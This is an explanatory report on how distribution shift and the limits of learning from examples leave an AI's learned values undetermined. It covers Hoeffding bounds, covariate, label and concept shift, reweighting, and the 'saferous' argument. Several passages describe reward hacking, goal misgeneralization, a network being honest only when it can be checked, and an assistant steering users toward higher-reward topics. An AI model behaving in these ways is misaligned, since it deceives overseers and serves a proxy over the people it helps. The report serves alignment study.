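# Violations of the IID assumption as a source of alignment failure in learned value functions

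## What the IID assumption says and what a learned value function is

In supervised learning, the most widespread form of machine learning, a developer collects examples with correct answers attached, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The developer hopes the rule will also answer new cases correctly. The mathematical case for that hope assumes that all cases, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. This is called the IID assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".

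Textbook applications of learning from examples mostly concern facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Developers now apply the same method to values by collecting human judgements of which outputs are better and fitting a network to them. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) describes alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and much of the work on it depends on networks of this kind. A system that learned its values from examples will meet situations unlike those examples, and what its values will favour there is an open question.

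### The two parts of the assumption

Cases are independent if knowing how one turned out gives no information about how another will. For two cases, this means the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) · P(x₂). Cases are identically distributed if each one, taken alone, has the same probability of any given outcome as the others. Neither property implies the other.

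Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a city supports a new tram line, and everyone in the city lives in apartment blocks of the same size. She picks one block at random and questions everybody in it. Any given interviewee is equally likely to be any resident of the city, so the answers are identically distributed. But they are not independent, because neighbours share a bus stop and often an income bracket, and a thousand answers from one block may carry little more information than a handful. Suppose instead that she draws each name separately at random, taking the first five hundred from the city's register and the next five hundred from a country town's. These answers are independent but not identically distributed, and the average of the first five hundred is a poor guide to the rest.

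An exercise in Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows an extreme failure of independence. The student must design variables that take the value 0 or 1 and all have the same distribution, but whose average is always at least one half away from the true mean. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and write the result down n times, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The true mean is 0.5, but the average of the list is always 0 or 1, however long the list is.

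People relied on the second part of the assumption long before it had a name. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) recounts how, in 1693, the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau (now Wrocław) to estimate how many townspeople were alive at each age. From this table he derived a price for life annuities, contracts that pay the buyer a yearly sum until death. The English crown was selling annuities for fourteen times the annual payout, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Halley's prices corrected this if English buyers died at the same ages as the people of Breslau. But annuity buyers may well have expected to live long, and Halley could not have learned from the Breslau records whether they resembled the townspeople.

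### Training error, held-out tests and Hoeffding's bound

A supervised learning algorithm starts from a set of candidate rules, for example all possible settings of a neural network's weights. A loss function puts a number on each mistake; in the simplest version the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Take a rule h and a sample S of n cases (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), where X is the input and Y the correct answer. The average loss on the sample is

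L_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)].

Training is a search for a rule that makes this average small. But the developer cares about the expected loss L(h), which is the average loss over the whole distribution the cases come from. Nobody can compute L(h) directly, because nobody has the whole distribution.

A low training loss is weak evidence of a low expected loss, because the search picked the rule for its fit to the training cases. Seldin illustrates this with the deliberately hopeless task of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the training sample is n random draws from them. If the candidate rules include every possible table of IDs and answers, some table fits the sample perfectly and has zero training loss. But at least half the students are missing from the sample, and the table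 can do no better than guess their answers, so its expected loss is at least one quarter.

The remedy is to set part of the data aside before training and to measure the finished rule on that part. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", by which he means this division of the data. It works because held-out cases and future cases come from the same distribution, and neither influenced the choice of rule. Swapping one for the other would leave the rule unchanged, so the held-out loss equals the expected loss on average. This reasoning doesn't apply to training cases, because replacing one with a new case might have produced a different rule.

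How far a single held-out measurement can stray from the expected loss depends on the number of cases. Wassily Hoeffding published the standard bound in 1963. For a rule fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent held-out cases from the distribution that defines L(h),

P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Call the probability of failure that one is willing to tolerate δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for the margin:

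ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

A network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer might be tested on 10,000 held-out comparisons with recorded human preferences. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the margin √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the measured and true error rates differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. If the network gets 28% of the held-out comparisons wrong, its error rate on new comparisons is between roughly 26.6% and 29.4%, provided the new comparisons come from the same distribution. With only 100 comparisons, the margin would be 13.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

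The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the difficulty of the subject, so it applies to a large language model as well as to a rule with a single threshold. It also has no term for the distance between the distribution of the test cases and that of future cases. If the two distributions differ, the theorem does not apply and gives no margin at all, not even a wider one. Even when it does apply, it concerns only an average, so rare but serious failures can occur even if the margin is small.

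Independence makes the average stay close to its expected value. Hoeffding's proof replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, and Seldin stresses that the proof fails at this step without independence. The inequality still holds when the cases come from different distributions. Applied to the pollster's mixed sample of city and country town, it correctly bounds the distance between her result and the average level of support across the two places. Identical distribution makes the expected value equal to the error on future cases, which is the figure the developer wanted. The held-out guarantee in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore requires both conditions, and also requires the test points to be independent of the training set.

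That further condition is easy to break. A team that trains 1,000 versions of a network and reports the best held-out score has used the held-out set to make a selection, so the winning score is biased in the team's favour. If the team fixed all the versions beforehand, it can correct the bound by adding up the 1,000 failure probabilities, which widens the margin on 10,000 comparisons from 1.4 to about 2.3 points. If earlier scores guided the design of later versions, that correction no longer applies, and the safe course is to use a fresh test set. One of the critics' complaints that Hardt lists is that researchers overfit to public benchmarks over time.

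### Policies, rewards and learning from human feedback

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. An action might be a move in a chess program or the next piece of text in a language model, where the policy is the network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, high for good results and low for bad ones. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more probable.

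For chess the reward is easy to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people. Developers begin with a language model that already writes fluently and have it produce two answers to the same prompt. A human annotator marks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

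P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. No human reads most of the answers written in that stage; the reward model scores them instead. Ji and colleagues call this kind of reward a proxy reward, since it approximates a true reward that comes from human preference.

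### Three things called a learned value function

In reinforcement learning textbooks, "value function" means specifically an estimate of future reward. Discussions of alignment use the term more loosely, and in this report a learned value function is any learned mapping from situations to how good they are. An assistant trained by RLHF involves up to three such mappings, and an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

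Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that her boiler has been broken for two weeks and asks whether she may stop paying rent. One draft answer tells her to go ahead. Another warns that withholding rent can put a tenancy at risk in many places and suggests that she write to the landlord first. Annotators prefer the cautious draft.

The reward model maps a prompt and a finished answer to a score, and if training went well it scores the cautious draft higher. This is ordinary supervised learning, so developers can hold back 10,000 comparisons and apply Hoeffding's bound, but this approach has two limitations even if the prompts never change. First, the comparisons may not be independent. If fifty annotators supplied all of them, each annotator's judgements will be correlated. In the extreme case, where the reward model is either right about all of an annotator's judgements or wrong about all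 of them, the effective sample is 50 and the margin is 19 points. Second, an error here means a disagreement with an annotator. Ji and colleagues note that annotators bring the biases of their backgrounds, that they have trouble judging complex tasks, and that a single reward model may be unable to represent the values of a diverse society. A reward model could match every held-out judgement and still have all of these faults.

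Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a further network, the critic, while training the policy. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a given state onwards. For the assistant, a state is the prompt together with the answer written so far. Once the draft reads "Yes, you can simply stop paying", a good critic's estimate falls, even though the reward model has not yet scored the answer. The algorithm compares the eventual score with the estimate and makes the wording more probable if the result was better than expected. The critic approximates V(s) = E[R | s], where R is the reward still to come and the expectation is over all the ways the current policy might continue from s. The correct value of the same half-written sentence therefore changes whenever the policy changes, so a held-out test of the critic on drafts from an earlier policy is valid only for that policy. Developers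 normally don't need the critic after training, and some algorithms don't use one.

Users interact with the policy, which has no labelled part that stores what is good. Its behaviour may still be systematic enough to describe as the pursuit of a goal, meaning the ranking of outcomes that best accounts for its choices. The assistant might reliably pick words that lead to accurate advice, or words that lead to advice that looks careful to an annotator. The tenant's question does not distinguish between these two goals, because the cautious answer fits both. Held-out tests record only answers, so the developer has to infer the goal from them. The same difficulty arises for developers who skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as some do.

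It is important to distinguish the reward model from the policy's goal because they can go wrong separately. Ji and colleagues classify most alignment failures as reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, though they acknowledge that some cases are hard to assign to one or the other. In reward hacking, the policy does well by a reward that fails to capture what people wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, which can happen even if the reward was specified perfectly. Better reward models would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

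A learned rule is guaranteed to do as well in use as it did in testing only if the cases encountered in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. This condition seldom holds for learned values, because a widely used assistant soon receives requests unlike any its annotators judged, some of them prompted by its own earlier answers.

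## How training and deployment can differ

Write x for a situation and y for the label a person gives it, such as "harmful" or "acceptable". The probability of meeting a situation together with a label splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

P(x) is how often each situation occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the situation. P(y) is the overall share of each label, and P(x|y) is how often each situation occurs among those with a given label. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between training and deployment. Three kinds of shift have standard names, based on which factor changes.

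### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). Suppose annotators judged an assistant's answers to questions about tenancies, and after launch people also ask it about wills. The annotators would apply the same standards to the new answers, but they never judged any. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this shift "individual selection bias" because they trace it to how the training inputs were selected. Their example is an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then must recognise them in paintings. An assistant can also cause a covariate shift through its own actions.

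Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a request counts as harmful if the sender intends harm, which the wording may not reveal. Questions about opening a lock without a key make up 10% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of all requests are harmful, a question about locks has a 17% chance of being harmful. If the harmful share rises to 20%, the same question has a 71% chance. A filter that refuses whenever harm is more likely than not should now refuse a question it used to answer, even though the definition of harm hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues give a medical equivalent, a pneumonia classifier trained while the disease is rare and used once it is common. The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. If the wording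 fully determined the label, a rise in harmful requests could also be a covariate shift.

Concept shift is a change in how situations relate to labels, where "the very definitions of labels can change", as the textbook puts it. For example, a family might ask for help with a letter that will keep a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother. Annotators in one country may mostly call a helpful answer kind, while annotators in another mostly call it deceptive, even if the request is equally common in both places. P(y|x) also changed in the lock example, but only because harmful senders had become more common, whereas here the annotators apply different standards.

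### Rare situations and missing ones

Within covariate shift, it matters a great deal whether the new situations were rare in training or absent from it. The support of a distribution is the set of situations it gives non-zero probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list four possibilities: the training and deployment supports match, the training support is wider, the deployment support is wider, or the two overlap only in part. They consider the last two more common nowadays because of biases in data collection. They also warn that the usual statistical tests for a shift are poor at showing whether the support has changed, since they give a positive result whether or not it has.

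Hoeffding's bound gives no guarantee across two distributions, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes, but some limits on the damage remain if the labels are unchanged. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss of a fixed rule in situation x, between 0 and 1. The training and deployment errors are

L_P = Σ P(x) · ℓ(x) and L_Q = Σ Q(x) · ℓ(x),

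where L_P is the error that held-out tests estimate. Subtracting gives

L_Q − L_P = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · ℓ(x).

A term in this sum is positive only if the situation has become more frequent, and since ℓ(x) is at most 1, the term is then at most Q(x) − P(x). The error therefore rises by no more than the total probability that these situations have gained. This total is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no situation in common. Whatever probability some situations gain, others lose, so the same reasoning limits a fall in the error:

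|L_Q − L_P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If a tenth of the probability moves to other situations, a rule with a 2% error rate in training has an error rate of at most 12% in deployment. The bound holds even if the new situations lie outside the training support. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a looser bound, which adds twice the probability that moves, plus a term for changed labels, to the training error. They name two drawbacks of measuring the shift this way: nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between the distributions, including ones that could never affect the rule's errors.

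The second bound applies if no situation becomes more than M times as frequent, so that Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) everywhere. It follows from an identity that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also takes as a starting point. The deployment error equals the training average of the loss multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities:

L_Q = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(x) ≤ M · L_P.

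Suppose a reward model misjudges every answer to tenants who need to break a lease to escape a violent partner, and judges everything else correctly. These tenants send 1% of the training requests, so the training error is 1%. Then a charity for victims of domestic violence adopts the assistant, and such requests become 40 times as frequent. The error rises to 40%, the maximum the bound allows, although the reward model hasn't changed. The total variation bound is also 40%, because it adds the 39-percentage-point increase in the share of these requests to the 1% training error.

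The factor of forty also multiplies the uncertainty of the test. If the developer measured the 1% error on 10,000 held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's margin is about 1.36 points, so the true training error could be as high as 2.36%. Forty times that is an error of about 94% for the charity's users, so the developer can guarantee them almost nothing, even after measuring a low error in a large test.

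For a situation outside the training support, P(x) is zero and no value of M is large enough. If such situations make up a share q of deployment, and M limits the increase for all the others, the best general guarantee of this form is

L_Q ≤ M · L_P + q.

Reducing training error shrinks the first term but does not change q. A system that makes no errors in training could still fail in every situation that training left out.

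In practice, the line between rare and missing inputs is blurred. A request that occurs once in ten million will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 100,000, and if it becomes common in deployment, M will be so large that the bound is useless. This is true even if every text has some tiny probability of being typed, so that nothing lies strictly outside the support.

### Repair by reweighting

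If the situations are the same and only their frequencies have changed, developers can correct for the change. The usual method is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training case by

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

In the charity's case, the requests about violent partners get a weight of 40 and the rest get a weight of 60/99, or about 0.61. The weighted training error is 0.01 × 40 = 0.40, which equals the deployment error. Developers can calculate this error before launch, or train on the weighted loss so that these requests count as much in training as they will in use. For label shift, the University of Pennsylvania's notes on *distribution shift* apply the same idea with weights that depend on the label. In the lock example, each harmful request would get a weight of 10.

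Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted training error equals the deployment error whenever the training support covers the deployment support. They also show that if it does not, and every case has at least a little loss, the weighted error is always lower than the deployment error, because there are no training cases to weight for situations that never occurred in training.

In one example, a classifier must predict whether a point is red or blue from its position in a two-by-two grid of squares. The 200 training points all come from the two left-hand squares, where the top one is red and the bottom one is blue, but deployment covers all four squares equally. Each left-hand square has half of the training probability and a quarter of the deployment probability, so weighting each training point by its deployment probability divided by its training probability gives every point a weight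 of one half. This halves all the losses, which doesn't change which classifier is best. The simplest classifier that fits the training data predicts red for the top row and blue for the bottom row. It is right everywhere if the right-hand squares repeat the pattern on the left, but only 50% accurate, the same as guessing, if their colours are reversed, and the training data is the same in both cases.

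Fang and colleagues propose collecting a few labelled examples from deployment, identifying those outside the training support, and adding them directly to the training loss. In one test, a network learned to tell odd from even using handwritten digits from 0 to 3, then had to classify all ten digits. With only two labelled examples of each digit from deployment, their method generally did better than ordinary weighting. Applying this to values requires someone to find the new situations and judge them, which is feasible for questions about wills but much less so for a decision that nobody foresees.

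Weighting can be fragile even inside the support. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that one or a few training cases can receive weights so large that they dominate the result. A standard rule of thumb estimates how many unweighted cases would be equally informative by dividing the number of cases by the average squared weight. For the charity, 10,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 610 unweighted ones. If the requests had made up 0.1% of training instead of 1%, the figure would be about 60.

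The developer also has to estimate the weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* shows that if the loss is at most 1, errors in the weights change the expected loss by no more than their average error over the training distribution. Keeping that error small is hard for text. *Mandoline* (2021), which uses weighting to evaluate models under shift, lists complex, high-dimensional data and mismatched supports as the two main obstacles. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that weighting can be unstable even when the shift seems minor.

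### When the judgements differ too

Both bounds and the weighting of situations assume that the labels are unchanged. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound without this assumption, for rules that give yes-or-no answers. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group of people's email and then serves a new user. For a rule h from a set H of candidate rules, their bound is

L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ.

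The term d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules in H can differ between training and deployment. For any pair of rules, this difference is the gap between the share of training situations on which they disagree and the share of deployment situations on which they disagree. The term d is twice the largest such gap. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled situations, with a correction for sample size.

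The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, L_P + L_Q, that any single rule in H achieves, where L_P uses the labels people give in training and L_Q uses the labels people give in deployment. The rule h\* achieves this minimum. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either h\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so L_Q(h) is at most L_Q(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than in training. In training, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most L_P(h) + L_P(h\*). Adding these terms gives the bound, because L_P(h\*) + L_Q(h\*) = λ.

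More training data cannot reduce λ, so it is often called the irreducible term. Suppose that 10% of requests in each of two countries are for letters that hide a diagnosis. Annotators in the two countries give opposite verdicts on these letters and agree on everything else. Any rule based only on the request must be wrong about each such letter in one country or the other, so λ is at least 0.1. A rule that matches the first country's verdicts perfectly has a 10% error rate in the second. The requests have the same distribution in both countries, so d is zero, and a developer who monitors only incoming requests will not detect the difference. If the request states where the family lives, a rule could follow each country's verdicts and λ could fall. Whether an assistant's values should vary by country in this way is a moral question that the bound does not settle.

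Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in labels to be small in practice. This assumption is reasonable for their language-processing examples, such as parts of speech, which depend on general properties of language. It is much stronger for values, which differ among annotators within one society. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute, and replaces it with the distance between the two labelling functions. For a reward model, this is the distance between the annotators' judgements and those of the people the system will serve. To measure it, developers have to collect judgements from those people as well.

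A small λ also means only that H contains some good rule, and training may have found a different one. A large neural network can represent so many rules that one of them probably fits both sets of labels if the labels are consistent. But some pair of those rules is also likely to agree throughout training and disagree in deployment, which makes d large. If H contains every possible rule, ½ · d equals the total variation distance, and the bound is no more informative than the simpler one.

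### Degrees of distance from the training data

These bounds treat all situations outside the support alike. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026), Seth Herd argues that dividing cases into IID and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because how well a network handles a new case depends on how far the case lies from the training data and in which direction. Herd used to work in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain, including one that learned to recognise objects such as forks. He pictures the training data as an island, and the table gives his fork examples with a parallel for an assistant trained on tenancy disputes.

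| Position | Herd's fork | Tenancy parallel |
|---|---|---|
| On the island (IID) | A training fork under held-out lighting and angles | Another question from the same pool |
| Near the shore | A new fork of similar design, at familiar angles | A broken lift, after training on boilers and windows |
| In a lake | Four tines, after training on three and five | A six-week delay in repairs, after training on two weeks and ten |
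| In a bay | Two or six tines, after training on three to five | A three-year delay, after training on at most ten weeks |
| Out at sea | A two-tined wooden fork, from below through a transparent table | Running a city's housing authority |

Herd compares training data to land and unfamiliar cases to water. A lake has training data on both sides, so a network that has learned that a fork is a handle with tines will probably get cases there right. A case in a bay is familiar in every respect but one, and in that respect it lies beyond anything the network has seen. Herd expects networks to get such cases wrong quite often, and notes that people might also wonder whether a six-tined object is really a fork. His example for values is an otherwise flawless assistant that notices that humans are only a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm. He places most current evaluations near the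 shore, and the step from training a chatbot to trusting it to run the world out at sea. If he is right, a good result on a test labelled "out-of-distribution" is weak evidence about decisions much further from the training data.

Herd uses the scheme to argue for broader training sets, but he offers no measurements for it and calls the comparison between vision and ethical judgement loose. The scheme also requires a way to describe the shape of the training distribution. Tines can be counted and delays can be ordered by length, but text has a vast number of dimensions and no natural order. A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows how to describe the shape of a language model's training distribution. One could measure how improbable a text is under the model, but the commenter considered this circular because it uses the model's own predictions to define what is unfamiliar to it.

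Herd replied that he doesn't know how to draw the map either, and doubts that anyone does. He thinks the relevant dimensions are abstract, such as harmlessness or following instructions, and depend on which distinctions the network learned in training. A network rewarded for honesty might have learned to be honest in general, or only when someone can check. A question whose answer nobody can check would be close to the training data for the first network and far from it for the second, even if both had trained on the same examples.

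## Why training examples leave values in new situations undetermined

Two networks can learn from the same examples and still value different things in a situation that neither has met. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, opened an online exchange about how dangerous this is by answering a common argument for pessimism. According to this argument, an agent whose motives only approximate what someone wants will harm that person once it becomes powerful, because it will push the approximation to extremes where it no longer holds. Turner objected that people already care about each other through approximate motives. Nothing in his head perfectly represents what his brother wants, yet he predicted that if he became very powerful and very intelligent, he would bring about a future that was good by his brother's values. He based the prediction on imagining himself in such situations, which he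 thought gave him fairly reliable knowledge of how he would act. In a second version, which does not require him to vouch for his own behavior, his brother gets the power, and Turner expects to be happy with the result because he knows his own values and knows his brother well.

One commenter replied that violations of the IID assumption were the most likely problem. Everything Turner knows about how he treats his brother comes from a life in which both had ordinary human intelligence. A mind with even ten times the computing power would be outside that range, so it could no longer interpolate between familiar cases, and its inductive biases would dominate its behaviour. The commenter expected this to end very badly for the brother, but supported this only with a general remark about differences in intelligence in real life.

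Another participant questioned Turner's introspection. Turner can tell that he would change course if he noticed a gap between what he was pursuing and what his brother wanted, but his ability to notice the gap also rests on approximations and could fail without warning. The participant remembered that as a small child he had definite but mistaken beliefs about the adult he would become. He conceded that caring about another person's values, whatever they turn out to be, may be a fairly simple motive. Someone who has that motive and corrects his mistakes as he learns more may need nothing more exact.

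Turner's case is a good reason to doubt that every imperfection in an agent's motives is fatal. It is weaker evidence about what a far more intelligent Turner would do, since nobody has observed one, and the commenter's pessimistic forecast has the same weakness. Both depend on what guides behaviour in situations the agent has not experienced.

### From shared examples to different values

The commenter's reply contains an argument that applies to any learned value function:

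1. Many value functions fit the training examples equally well.
2. Some of them disagree about situations that the examples do not cover.
3. The examples give no grounds for preferring one of these to another.
4. What the system values in those situations therefore depends on its inductive bias.
5. Nothing in the training ensures that this bias favours what people want.

It follows that a system can acquire unwanted values for new situations even if its training went perfectly.

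Benjamin Plaut, who studies how AI systems should act in unfamiliar situations, illustrates the problem with a robot that learns to make coffee. In training, the work surface holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, the robot finds a vase there. Suppose that its learned value function has the form

V = (cups of coffee made) − c · (vases broken).

No vase breaks in training, so the second term is zero whatever the value of c. With c = 100, the robot will reach around the vase. With c = 0, it will knock the vase over if that saves a second, and with c = −100, it will break the vase on purpose. All three robots have the same training record, and their records would still match after a million more cups made on a clear surface.

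Adding vases to the training would determine c, but the same problem would arise for any other object the training left out. Plaut doubts that anyone can cover every case in a general setting, partly because some situations a system will face do not exist yet when its developers train it.

Most people feel sure that the robot should spare the vase because they know, from outside the coffee examples, that vases cost money and that owners are attached to them. A robot trained on more than coffee-making might learn this too. The argument is therefore strongest for a learner that starts with no knowledge beyond its examples.

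### Counting the rules that fit

No Free Lunch theorems formalize the claim that training examples leave values in new situations undetermined. They show that no learner beats chance on average across all possible problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version for finite sets whose proof needs only counting.

Take n situations and k possible labels. A rule assigns one label to each situation, so it amounts to a table with n rows and one of k labels in each row. There are kⁿ such tables. The learner sees the correct labels for m of the situations, which fixes m rows. The other n − m rows are free, with k choices for each, so the number of rules that fit the data is

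k^(n−m).

Now choose any unseen situation and any label for it. This fixes one more row and leaves n − m − 1 free, so the number of rules that fit the data and also give that label is

k^(n−m−1).

In every unseen situation, the rules that fit the data divide equally among the k possible labels, with 1/k of the rules assigning each label.

Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example with 19 inputs, numbered 0 to 18, and the same 19 numbers as possible outputs. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could still have any output, so 19¹⁶ rules fit, or about 288 quintillion. For the input 0, each of the 19 possible outputs is given by exactly 19¹⁵ of these rules, about 15 quintillion, so the three examples alone don't determine what the learner should predict.

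Most people would guess that the output equals the input, so that 0 gives 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result replaced by its remainder after division by 19, fits the same three observations. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero and the product disappears. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves the remainder 9.

Choosing from a small set of candidates makes it less likely that a rule fits by luck, but it does not by itself justify rejecting this rule as too complicated. There are 361 rules of the form a·x + b, but there are also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a·x + b, and the odd-looking rule is one of them. The second set seems contrived because the terms x³ − 4x² come from a rule designed to fit the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that, without a prior preference for straight lines, neither set is better justified than the other. Statistical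 theory supports using a small set of candidates but does not identify which small set contains a good rule.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's bound. The two rules agree at 4, 8 and 11 and disagree at the other 16 inputs. If a developer tests them on random draws from all 19 inputs, one draw exposes the wrong rule with probability 16/19, and two draws do so with probability 1 − (3/19)², or about 97.5%. If the test cases come only from 4, 8 and 11, no number of them will expose it. These results are the same whether the outputs are facts or scores for how good a situation is.

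Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot teach a learner which rules to prefer. The same count applies when each whole problem is treated as a single situation and its correct rule as the label. After any number of solved problems, every possible rule for the next one is still consistent with the record. They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule, in which only those that give the right output survive each day. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all rules, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on a fourth day with a new input.

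A developer who argues that the next model will turn out well because earlier ones did is relying on a preference that the record cannot justify, as is anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow. The theorem is correct, but on its own it gives no more reason to distrust a machine's values than to distrust any other prediction.

### What choices leave open about rewards

Human judgements can leave a value function partly undetermined even in the situations that training covers. A reward model's predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. The developer could therefore add any number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, without changing any predicted preference.

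Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question about a boiler at 2 and 1 points, and two answers to a question about a will the same way. A second model is identical except that it adds 50 points to every answer about wills. Annotators compare answers to the same question, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two models. The difference is harmless while the assistant only answers the prompts it receives. But if reinforcement learning trains the assistant on the total reward for a conversation, and the assistant can influence what the user asks next, the second model rewards it for steering tenants who ask about boilers towards the subject of wills.

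The problem is worse for a developer who tries to infer rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person might do. Ruling that one out still leaves many others, because a developer can't learn from people's choices how they value options they never had. Someone who always takes the bus in a town without trams might love trams or hate them. Watching her in a town that has both would help. In general, watching people in more varied surroundings narrows the possibilities, but only for surroundings that already exist.

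### Safe and "saferous"

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the argument to AI safety by defining "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that is true throughout training and false at some point in deployment. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous. A developer who thinks she is training a system to be safe could therefore describe the same procedure just as accurately as training it to be saferous. A system that learned to be saferous would become dangerous once E stopped being true.

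The word is modelled on "grue", from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

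Goodman's puzzle shows that whether a concept has an exception built in depends on the language used to define it. This makes it hard to say precisely why "saferous" is more artificial than "safe." Let "unsaferous" mean dangerous while E holds and safe otherwise. In a language with only the words "saferous" and "unsaferous," "safe" would have to be defined as saferous while E holds and unsaferous otherwise. For a neural network, the distinctions it already represents internally play the role of the language.

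Some versions of E are useful for a network to represent. For example, whether a person can check an answer helps predict how annotators will judge it. A network could use this distinction to be honest only when someone can check, and annotators who sometimes reward convincing errors would push it in that direction. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training, work by introducing a condition that was absent in training.

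Nearly all of the 288 quintillion rules have no pattern, and a network is unlikely to learn any of those. The worrying alternatives are the few that are about as natural as the intended value. Researchers have trained game-playing agents that acquired goals of this kind.

### Why networks generalise anyway

Language models can answer new questions about chemistry and translate sentences they have never seen, which would be impossible if the theorem described real learners. They must therefore favour some rules over others before they see any data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that points to one source of this preference. In a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even choosing at random among the weight settings that fit the data would tend to produce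 one of these simpler functions. It remains open whether the preference extends to everything that a short computer program could express, and how it affects practical training methods.

The effect of such a preference on "saferous" is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose a learner assigns prior probabilities to the two rules. Both fit every training example perfectly, so the examples leave their relative probability unchanged:

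P(safe | data) / P(saferous | data) = P(safe) / P(saferous).

Ebtekar and colleagues take Solomonoff induction as their ideal method. It considers every possible program and gives one of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L). If a rule that is safe only while condition E holds takes ten more bits to describe than the plain rule of always being safe, the odds in favour of the plain rule are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. But ten bits can specify any of 1,024 conditions, and the conditional rules for all of them together weigh as much as the plain rule. The learner could therefore consider each exception very unlikely and still give even odds that there is some exception. The real risk is smaller, because only conditions that fail in deployment would do harm, but the developer does not know which ones those are.

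The calculation also assumes that the intended value is the simpler one. If "give accurate advice that serves this tenant" takes longer to describe than "give advice that annotators approve of", the same preference for simplicity favors the second.

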